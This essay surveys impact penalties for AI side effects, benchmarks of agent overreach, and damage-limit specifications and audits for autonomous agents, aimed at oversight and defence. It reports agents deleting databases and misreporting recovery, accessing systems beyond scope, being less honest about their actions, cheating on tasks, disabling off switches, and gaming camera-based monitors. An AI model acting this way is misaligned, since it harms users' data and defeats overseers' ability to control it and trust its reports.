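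Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals, called auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue. The penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue them:

AUP reward = task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

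Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i after the action, and λ is the weight. The division makes the penalty comparable across different worlds.

A small grid shows how both measures work. Cells 1, 2 and 3 form the top row, and cells 4, 5 and 6 lie directly beneath them. The agent starts in cell 1, a vase stands in cell 2, and the goal is cell 3. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step. The direct route takes two steps but breaks the vase, while the detour through cells 4, 5 and 6 takes four steps and leaves the vase intact.

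This world has 11 possible states. The agent can be in any of five cells while the vase is intact, or in any of six once it is broken. The agent can reach all 11 states from the start but only six after it breaks the vase, so relative reachability is 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour puts nothing out of reach, so it has no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, the direct route earns 48 − 0.45β points in total, and the detour earns 46. The agent therefore takes the detour only if β is above 4.4.

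Suppose AUP uses two auxiliary goals. Goal A gives one point for reaching cell 4, and goal B gives one point for reaching cell 5 with the vase intact. Each step needed to get there reduces the reward by 10%. The table shows the penalty for each possible first step, before multiplying by λ.

| First step | Goal A | Goal B | Total change | Penalty after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
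| Move down to cell 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Move right and break the vase | 0.81 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The penalty for breaking the vase is almost five times the penalty for moving down. Moving down is harmless, but it is still penalised because it brings the agent closer to both goals and AUP penalises any change, including a gain. The total penalty is 0.63λ for the direct path and 0.42λ for the detour. The detour's extra steps lose the agent two points, so it spares the vase only if λ is above about 9.5.

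Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses, because an agent that expects somebody to turn it off can pursue more goals if it disables the off switch. A measure that counted only losses would not penalise this. However, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalising gains also penalises improvements that people want.

### Results in grid worlds

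Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each combination of baseline and impact measure and scored their behaviour from 0 (the unsafe behaviour) to 1 (the best possible), averaging over 20 runs. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but adding either a relative reachability or an AUP penalty with the starting-state baseline reduced the score to 0. In the vase world, most penalties with the inaction baseline led to offsetting, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

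Penalties also helped in a third test world, where the shortest path pushes a box into a corner and the agent can never get it out. The agent without a penalty scored 0, while agents penalized with relative reachability or AUP scored close to 1 with every baseline. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well in all three worlds.

These scores show what a penalty can achieve with a well-chosen weight. For each combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best safety score. Designers can choose a weight this way only if they already know which behaviour is unsafe, and an impact penalty is supposed to work without that knowledge.

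In 2019, Turner and colleagues compared methods in five grid worlds where the agent could trap a crate, bump into a person, disable its off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back, or block a pallet on its way to somebody. AUP with the stepwise baseline produced the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability failed with the off switch and the vase, but it was tested with the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also have passed with AUP's design choices, so the results are better evidence about baselines than about which measure is better.

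AUP's auxiliary goals in these tests were chosen at random. The default was 30, but five were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent able to achieve one goal is often able to achieve others. An agent that stays able to pursue a few arbitrary goals will then usually preserve what its designers care about, even if they never specified it.

With a penalty weight above 1, the agent never entered the goal cell, for a reason unrelated to safety. Entering it ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue no auxiliary goals, and the formula counted this as a total loss of ability.

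### SafeLife: side effects in a chaotic world

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test agents where side effects are numerous and hard to predict, unlike in a grid world where the only possible accident is breaking a single vase. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Changing a single cell can therefore destroy or create patterns far away.

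The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect its reward, and the test is whether it leaves them alone. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

Because the world is chaotic, two runs can differ greatly even if the agent does no lasting harm. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore average 1,000 successive states after the agent finishes, do the same for a copy of the level without the agent, and compare the two averages. A difference of zero means no side effects. They trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, and tested each agent on 100 levels per task.

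| Task | Weight | Share of task completed | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, no spawners | 0 | 48% | 0.35 | – |
| | 1 | 42% | 0.21 | – |
| | 2 | 27% | 0.13 | – |
| Remove patterns, no spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.27 | – |
| | 1 | 70% | 0.19 | – |
| | 2 | 53% | 0.10 | – |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
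| | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer but reduced its performance somewhat. With spawners, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised side effects on yellow cells from 0.09, about what random variation alone would produce, to 0.91. The agent kept clearing away new yellow cells because they had not been there at the start. It took an average of 988 steps per level instead of 131. At a weight of 1.5, the agent caused almost no damage but did almost none of its task.

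Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. SafeLife has billions of states, far too many for the method used in the grid worlds. They used a neural network to compress the agent's view into a single number, which had no known connection to green patterns, and made that number the only auxiliary goal.

In the level with spawners, an agent trained with AUP caused 39% as many side effects as one trained without a penalty, and earned 11% more reward. Without spawners, it caused 28% as many side effects in an easy building task and 63% as many in a harder version, where it earned less reward. In the removal task, it still caused three-quarters as many. An agent trained with the simple starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in two of the three tasks without spawners, but usually earned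 no reward in the level with spawners.

AUP did best where the world changed by itself, as a real environment does. But Turner and colleagues tested their agents on the levels the agents had trained on, usually only eight, and side effects tended to increase with more levels. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, the opposite of the grid-world result, and the researchers could not explain why.

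### Later methods

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), a follow-up to SafeLife, trains for safety separately from the task. It uses the game's information about side effects to train a second, virtual agent, which can then guide agents on other tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defines a side effect as anything that makes later tasks harder, and rewards the agent for staying able to do them. This definition is easier for designers to apply, since they can often say what a place might be used for even if they cannot list everything that could go wrong there.

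Others changed what counts as harm. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse, the choice that led some grid-world agents to disable their off switches. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weight times the rate at which an action causes harm compared with a reference action. One example is surgery for patients with early-stage disease, some of whom would have had a better quality of life with a less invasive treatment. The reference action serves as the baseline, but it can be a sensible standard treatment instead of doing nothing.

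Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language models, for which nobody can calculate the value of every state. Several smaller models act as overseers and score each action the agent is considering. The penalty is the sum of the differences between their scores for that action and for a cautious default. After every step, the system adjusts the weight:

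new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of violations the designers will accept, η sets the size of the adjustment, and the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise. If α and η are both 0.1, each violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level when one step in ten is a violation.

Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games in which human annotators had marked harmful or dishonest choices. Without a penalty, the agent committed violations in 21.5% of steps and earned an average of 54 points. With a target of 10%, the violation rate was 10.9% and the average score was 49. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the score fell to 39.5, not much above the 35 points earned by always choosing the safest option.

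The method has a mathematical guarantee, but only over many steps. If a weight of 0.8 is enough to force the cautious choice everywhere, then after 100 steps with η at 0.1, the guarantee allows a violation rate nine percentage points above the target. After 10,000 steps, the margin is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The method also learns from violations after they happen, and Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It could help with a mild harm that recurs often, such as a vehicle stirring up slightly too much mud, but not with a single breach of a sealed lake.

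### How often language-model agents cause side effects

Recent tests of language-model agents mostly compare what an agent did with what it had permission to do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. For each task, researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program flagged every other change. The researchers call the flagged changes collateral damage, although the test checks only whether changes were authorised, not whether they caused harm.

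The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. A test that checked only the goal would have passed those runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for the most careful model to 25.9% for the least careful, though both completed most tasks. It was highest, at 38.8%, for ambiguous requests, such as when two emails matched the user's description and the agent picked one without asking. Telling agents to confirm before acting reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models but lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. A machine without a link to its operator cannot ask, so the operator would have to specify in advance what it should do when its instructions are unclear.

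Coding agents can do more lasting damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a folder that contains temporary files and the only copy of some passwords. When a user asked for the folder to be tidied, three of the four agents deleted the passwords too. Over about 7,500 runs, three products that act without asking exceeded their permission in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for a product that asks before continuing.

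The wording of the request made a large difference. In the paired tests, one of the products never overstepped when the request spelled out what the agent was allowed to do, but it overstepped 17.1% of the time without that passage. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for measurement, because ordinary users rarely write such a list. Operators of remote machines do write down limits before departure, so the result with explicit permissions may be more relevant to them. However, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, found that one of three recent models kept bypassing the protection on a file after an explicit written ban, while the other two stopped completely.

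Measured rates depend heavily on the test. Lim and Neo continued real coding sessions instead of inventing scenarios, and about seven in ten runs got the lowest possible score for overreach. But across the three situations they set up, the rate of unwanted behaviour ranged from 1% to 94% of runs. *SNARE* (2026) reports out-of-scope actions in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, but its designers searched for scenarios that would provoke them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found unrequested test and draft scripts in up to 79% of runs on some tasks. A percentage that counts stray scripts and deleted password files equally is a poor measure of harm, because a stray script is usually a nuisance while a deleted password file can be a disaster.

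Two other projects take the severity of damage into account. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) counts only the data still missing after the database's own undo function has restored what it can. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) rates coding agents on a scale from 0 to 4, where small changes that a user can easily reverse score well and unauthorised deletions score badly. Both rely on the fact that a file stays the same until somebody changes it, which makes the no-action baseline easy to record, and that a copy can restore it. Remote environments such as the seabed change without human action and cannot be restored from a copy.

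### Learning what people mind

An agent could also learn from people which side effects matter. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight and learning the weights from human feedback. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* proposes learning the list of future tasks in the same way. Overman and Bayati's overseers are a rough version of this idea, since each is a model that evaluates one concern, such as honesty or the prevention of harm.

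Rohin Shah and others developed another method in 2019, which infers people's preferences from the state of a room. If a vase is still standing where people often walk, they must have taken care to avoid it, so the agent should too. This works in a house or a factory, but nobody has arranged the deep seabed or the surface of Mars, so an agent that finds an intact sponge field on the seabed can infer only that no machine has been through it yet.

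Human feedback has a similar weakness in remote places, because people can only object to damage they know about. Few people could say how much they would mind losing a worm species that biologists have not yet described.

### Objections to impact penalties

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, call the early results promising for some types of side effects but say important challenges remain. They trace these to basic design decisions, so better training alone would probably not remove them.

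One objection to impact penalties is that every action changes almost everything. A vehicle that stirs up a little mud alters the path of every particle nearby, so an exact comparison with undisturbed water would always show an enormous deviation. SafeLife compares averages instead, because the average turbidity might be the same even if the particles are in different places. This works if the system settles into a stable pattern and somebody can simulate it without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley had a perfect simulator and still used the method only to score agents, not to train them.

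More fundamentally, choosing what to preserve is a value judgement. Unweighted relative reachability treats every state as equally worth keeping, whether it differs from another by the position of a pebble or by the existence of a species. AUP did work with random goals in both the grid worlds and SafeLife, but it measures the agent's own abilities. A collector that crushes a sponge can still drive, dig and take pictures as well as before, so its penalty may be close to zero. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary goals.

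The designers could add a goal such as keeping the sponge field alive for at least a year. They would then be listing what matters after all, but a list of things to preserve can be much shorter than a list of harms. This one goal, for example, would cover crushing, burying and poisoning the sponges.

The choice of weight also looks arbitrary. In the six-cell grid, the agent spares the vase when β is 5 but not when it is 4, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either value. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is cautious in a simulator, where the designers can watch each attempt. On a real mission, they would learn only whether the agent gets its work done, because the damage may take years to appear.

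Even a well-chosen weight applies to one agent at a time. Suppose a sponge species survives in a region as long as 100 of its 1,000 patches remain, and 1,000 vehicles destroy one patch each. Each vehicle's baseline includes the damage done by the others. The first 900 are penalized only for their own patches, because the species would survive either way, and only the 901st is penalized for the extinction. As with satellites, somebody would have to set a limit for the whole fleet and count the total damage.

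Finally, an agent can satisfy the formula while defeating its purpose. The agents that put the vase back and cleared away the yellow cells both reduced their penalties by doing harm. Researchers corrected these faults by changing the baseline or the measure, but they noticed them because the worlds were small enough to watch. A correction can also create a new fault. For example, counting only losses encourages improvements but does not penalize disabling an off switch. Designers can test for the tricks they know about, but a more capable agent is more likely to find others.

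### A formula and a public assessment

An impact penalty and an environmental impact assessment involve nearly the same choices. Both need a no-action baseline. Choosing auxiliary goals resembles scoping, because an effect that the designers leave out at that stage is not penalised later. Setting the penalty's weight resembles judging how significant an impact is. Both methods allow serious damage if the benefit seems large enough, whereas a spore limit for a Mars lander applies however valuable the mission is.

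The formula's advantage is that it affects every decision, because an agent can calculate its penalty before each movement, even in places that no planner foresaw. An assessment, by contrast, is done before the work starts, and the Antarctic ones seem to have had little effect. A penalty with a high enough weight will change what the agent does, though not always for the better.

The choices in an impact assessment, however, are written in words, and outsiders can dispute them, as Russia's treaty partners did over Lake Vostok. If a mining company wrote in its impact statement that it would rescue some animals and then kill them to restore the predicted outcome, readers would object. An agent can arrive at the same plan because of its baseline, and an engineer reading the formula might not notice. A regulator would need to see the baseline, the auxiliary goals, the weight and recordings of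 the agent in test worlds, since the grid-world researchers found most of these faults by watching agents act.

The two methods also differ in whether people can check the baseline. A mining contractor has to leave a zone unmined, and scientists can go back and sample it. An agent's no-action baseline exists only in its model of the world. If the model predicts that a sponge field would have died anyway, the agent receives no penalty for destroying it, and afterwards nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

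## Writing and auditing a damage limit for an AI agent

To show that an agent stays within a damage limit, an operator has to write the limit in a document separate from the agent, in terms that an outsider can measure. The older regimes provide most of what such a document needs.

This specification is for an untethered, hovering collector like the one Impossible Metals is developing. An AI agent decides where the collector goes and which nodules it takes. The collector will work for 24 hours at a depth of 4,000 metres while its ship is away, and it will have no contact with any person. All the numbers in the specification are illustrative.

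### A specification for 24 hours on the seabed

The company first lists what the agent must protect: animals that live on nodules and are big enough for a camera to see, some of the bare nodules their young could settle on, and everything outside the plot. To keep some bare surfaces, the agent must leave one nodule in three in place without examining it. The list omits the worms and microbes in the mud under the picked nodules, and putting it in writing gives biologists a chance to object before the dive.

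Sponges and corals stay in place, so a photographic survey from a month before the dive can serve as their baseline. Suppose it found a visible animal on one nodule in ten. The natural cloudiness of the water changes from day to day, so a sensor moored up-current measures it during the dive and sends the readings to the vehicle by sound. Neither baseline depends on the agent's prediction of what would have happened if the agent had not been there.

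The survey covered a plot 200 metres square. Everything outside it is forbidden, including ground nobody has looked at. The vehicle starts with a position error of up to 5 metres, which grows by 1 metre an hour, and it needs 3 metres to stop. A runtime monitor (the simple overriding program described earlier) therefore keeps the vehicle at least 8 metres inside the edge at first and 32 metres inside after 24 hours. The usable area shrinks from 184 metres square to 136, so the agent should work near the edges first.

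The damage limit for the dive is 200 occupied nodules. These count towards a yearly limit of 10,000 for the whole site, however many vehicles work there.

Nobody can count the losses during the dive, because the animals lost are the ones the software failed to see. The proxy is the number of occupied nodules that the software does see and leaves alone. In earlier trials it recognised 95% of them, with a plausible range of 92% to 97%, and the company has to assume the worst value. At 92%, the vehicle takes 8 occupied nodules for every 92 it leaves:

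estimated loss = occupied nodules seen × 8/92

The estimated number of occupied nodules taken reaches 200 when the software has recognized 2,300 occupied nodules. If the true recognition rate is 95%, the vehicle will by then have examined about 24,200 nodules and taken about 121 occupied ones. It could have examined 30,000 in the full 24 hours, so the safety margin reduces the day's work by about a fifth.

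A dirty lens would make this proxy badly underestimate the loss. If recognition fell to 50%, the vehicle would examine all 30,000 nodules, detect 1,500 animals and estimate a loss of 130, while actually taking the 1,500 it missed. The stopping rule therefore checks detections against the survey. If the software detects animals on fewer than 7% of nodules in any hour, the monitor ends the picking, because either the camera is failing or the ground differs from the survey. The monitor also ends it when 2,300 animals have been detected, or if sediment in the water stays at least 6 milligrams per litre above the level at the mooring for ten minutes. The agent may stop earlier but cannot overrule the monitor or restart the picking.

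After a stop, the vehicle folds its arms, rises slowly so that its thrusters do not stir up mud, and surfaces in an agreed area away from shipping. If every computer fails, a metal link that corrodes in seawater releases the ballast after about 30 hours, and the vehicle floats up. Like a naturally compliant orbit, this works without any command. The ballast stays on the seabed, which the permit should mention.

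The recorder stores a photograph of each nodule before the arms touch it, along with the time, position and raw sensor readings. At one megabyte each, the photographs take up about 30 gigabytes. The agent can add entries but cannot change or delete them, and its own summary of the dive does not count as evidence.

For the outside check, the regulator picks 300 nodules at random from the hold, and an independent laboratory looks for animals or the marks where they were attached. The laboratory should find one or two occupied nodules if the vehicle worked as it did in trials, and about 16 with the dirty lens.

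### The same list for an agent on live computer systems

Suppose a retailer has an AI agent merge duplicate customer records between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., when orders keep arriving but no engineer is awake. The table gives a specification, again with illustrative numbers, and compares each line with the seabed version.

| Line | Overnight software agent | How well the line carries over |
|---|---|---|
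| Protected things | Customer records, passwords, backups, other organisations' systems | Well |
| Baseline | A copy of the database at 10 p.m. and a log of customers' later changes | Well, if the log separates the agent's changes from everyone else's |
| Forbidden zones | No passwords for payments or backups, no internet access | Better than on the seabed, if somebody tests the barriers |
| Total damage | 500 records changed in error, nothing irreversible | Only for changes that staff can undo |
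| Proxy and margin | Number of records changed; stop at 400 because a batch of 100 may be under way | Well for the amount of change, badly for its seriousness |
| Stopping rule | A doubtful match, a failed command or the limit on changes | Well |
| Safe end state | Finish or undo the current batch, then cancel the agent's access | Needs a new design for each system |
| Records | A log on a machine that the agent cannot alter | Well, if the agent has no other way to reach that machine |
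| Outside check | Another team compares 300 changed records with the 10 p.m. copy | Better, because the original still exists |

A vehicle that loses track of its position can drift across a boundary, but an agent without a password for the payment system should be unable to get in. The retailer can use the copy of the database to repair a bad merge, but it cannot recall an email or a password that has left the company. It can therefore tolerate some mistaken merges but should withhold any access that would let the agent do irreversible harm.

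The number of changes is a crude measure of damage, because one of the 500 records might belong to a customer who places half the company's orders. Stopping the agent also needs care, because cutting it off halfway through a batch may leave new orders referring to customer numbers that no longer exist.

### What agents did on real systems in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that protecting live data no longer depended on the agent following an instruction.

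The same month, a Google coding agent destroyed a user's files while reorganizing them. It tried to create a folder, did not detect that the command had failed, and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder. The computer treated the folder's name as a new file name, so each file overwrote the last. A rule to stop after any failed command would have saved the files.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from that year in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Each time, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Only a sentence in the instructions defined the forbidden zone, and nobody had made sure that the barrier existed.

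Anthropic's records contained all four incidents, but its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three. In August, while collecting material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, the company discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found no further cases as serious as the four. Even with complete records, an auditor therefore needs to know which ones to search. When Claude is used to look for Claude's misconduct, the reviewer may also have the same blind spot as the model under review.

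In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and had it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. That rate does not apply to ordinary use, because the testers ran the model without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

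OpenAI had a similar problem. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July, and that OpenAI said in August it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

The following month OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, in a story republished by CNA as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, gives the reasons, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than the previous model about what it had and had not done, and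 more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Either fault would undermine the retailer's specification. An agent that tries to use outside tools tests every barrier, and an agent that misreports its actions makes its log worthless. OpenAI found both faults before release, which is evidence that internal tests can stop a product. But the company also set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as a failure.

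### What a safety case adds

The specification sets a limit for the collector, and a safety case is the argument that the vehicle will keep to it. The company would break this main claim into smaller ones, including that the software recognises at least 92% of occupied nodules, that the monitor will stop the picking in time, and that the vehicle will surface even if its computers fail. Each claim needs its own evidence and a list of the conditions that would make it false.

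To measure the recognition rate, biologists could label photographs of occupied nodules from the site and count how many the software finds. If it found all of the first 36, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 92%. But software with a true rate of 95% would miss at least one of the 36 about five times out of six, so the company would need several hundred photographs and a rule that allows some misses. The ballast release is simpler to test, because engineers can put the metal links in cold, salty water under pressure and time how long they last.

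Writing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and were looking for documents to support that conclusion.

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest published equivalents for AI. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the models the company had deployed by summer 2025. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

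Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The next three are that known misalignment will probably do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's general behaviour is very unlikely, and that misalignment that appears only in certain situations will probably do little harm. Two more concern the chance that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. The last two are that the company has considered enough kinds of threat, and that there is little risk that somebody has deliberately engineered a misaligned model.

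Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, as the retailer must. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes and behaving better in them than in real use.

The eight claims depend on one another more than a list suggests. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has a dangerous tendency that the tests missed, and monitoring stops nine out of ten harmful actions. Multiplying gives a risk of 1 in 1,000. But a model that can hide a tendency from tests may also be able to hide its actions from the monitors, and then the risk stays close to 1 in 100. The National Research Council raised the same objection to multiplying survival rates for microbes on the way to Europa. Anthropic rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from severe hidden misalignment of the general kind,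 so a lot depends on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

### What outside reviewers could establish

METR has reviewed several of these reports. In March 2026 it agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 enabling a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it found several supporting claims weak and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed (METR, 2026). It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Weeks of use by many people provide real evidence against common faults but little against rare ones, as did the Nimrod's 30 years of flying.

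The October review of the August report had a narrower basis. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

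Jurkovic and colleagues could use Anthropic's own documents to judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence. They also saw examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they could not discover anything the company had failed to notice or write down, just as a planetary protection officer could not have learned from Curiosity's paperwork that the box had been opened. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

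For a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold gives little warning if experts with access to internal data cannot agree whether a model has crossed it.

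Critics doubt that such reviewers are independent enough. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR has published findings that Anthropic would probably not have chosen but cannot order the company to do anything.

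Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing because companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the quality of the evaluators' work. Cotra's criticism of vague claims is fair for claims about losing control of AI in general. For a narrower task, an operator can already write a claim that an auditor could test, such as "no more than 500 records changed in error".

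A new Illinois law is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much an audit reveals will still depend on what the auditor is allowed to see and on whether the company's claims are precise enough to check.

A year is also a long time between audits. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September alone. METR (2026) argues for periodic assessments of a whole company instead of one check at each model's release. These assessments can cover models that a company uses only internally, but they still have to be frequent enough to keep up with new models.

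### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike spores, an AI agent can change its behaviour in response to being measured. Suppose the company trains the collector's agent to bring up as many nodules as possible, and each dive ends once the software has detected 2,300 animals. Flying a little higher blurs the pictures, so the software detects fewer animals and the dive lasts longer. Training would reward this habit even if nobody intended it and the agent had no concept of cheating. The camera would then fail in the same way as with the dirty lens, but the agent might keep the share of animals detected just above the 7% at which the dive stops.

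Language models already show related behaviour. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR study of agents at four AI companies, reports cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only better at safety tests.

Software also changes after approval, often more than a sealed spacecraft, which can be recontaminated but usually keeps the same parts. A company can replace an agent's model overnight, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a more capable version can be worse at staying within its task. The collector's permit could name the exact software version and require the photograph test again after any change. This is harder for the retailer, because the model may run on another company's servers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot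 Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic tried to deal with updates in its 2025 pilot by stating which future models its conclusions would cover. But the developer then has to judge whether a new model is covered, much as satellite companies first decide for themselves whether a design change is major.

Damage from software may not stay in one place either. A stolen password works equally well anywhere and can be copied without limit, whereas a sediment plume thins out with distance and scientists can measure an undisturbed zone elsewhere. Many companies may also run the same model. If 10,000 companies each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious incident per night, they would average about 37 incidents a year between them. A faulty update could cause many more at once because it would reach all 10,000.

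These differences make the spore count a poor model for testing an agent, but the other safeguards are still useful, and some matter more when the machine can adapt. An agent can learn to influence its own camera, but it cannot influence which 300 nodules a regulator will pick from the hold. This check is reliable only if the company keeps the laboratory's results out of the agent's training. Otherwise the next version may learn to leave the kinds of animals that the laboratory finds and take the ones it overlooks.

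Strict defaults help because nobody has to foresee how an agent might evade the limit. If unsurveyed ground is closed and missing data end the dive, an agent gains nothing by failing to look. But work is also lost whenever a sensor fails by accident.

A physically enforced cumulative limit can work even if every proxy fails. If one nodule in ten is occupied, a vehicle with room for 30,000 nodules could take 3,000 occupied ones if its software detected none of them. A vehicle that works as tested stops after collecting about 21,900, so a hold for 22,000 would reduce the worst case to 2,200 without reducing the normal catch. For the first dive, the company could fit a hold for only 2,000 nodules. The vehicle could then take at most about 200 occupied ones however badly the agent behaved, and the laboratory could check the catch before anyone fitted a larger hold.

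The retailer can similarly give the agent a copy of 500 records on the first night, check the results in the morning, and then merge them into the live database. Neither method works for an agent with open internet access, because nothing like the size of a hold limits what it could do there. In that case the operator has to rely on barriers, and should have someone other than the agent's developer try to get through them before the agent starts work.
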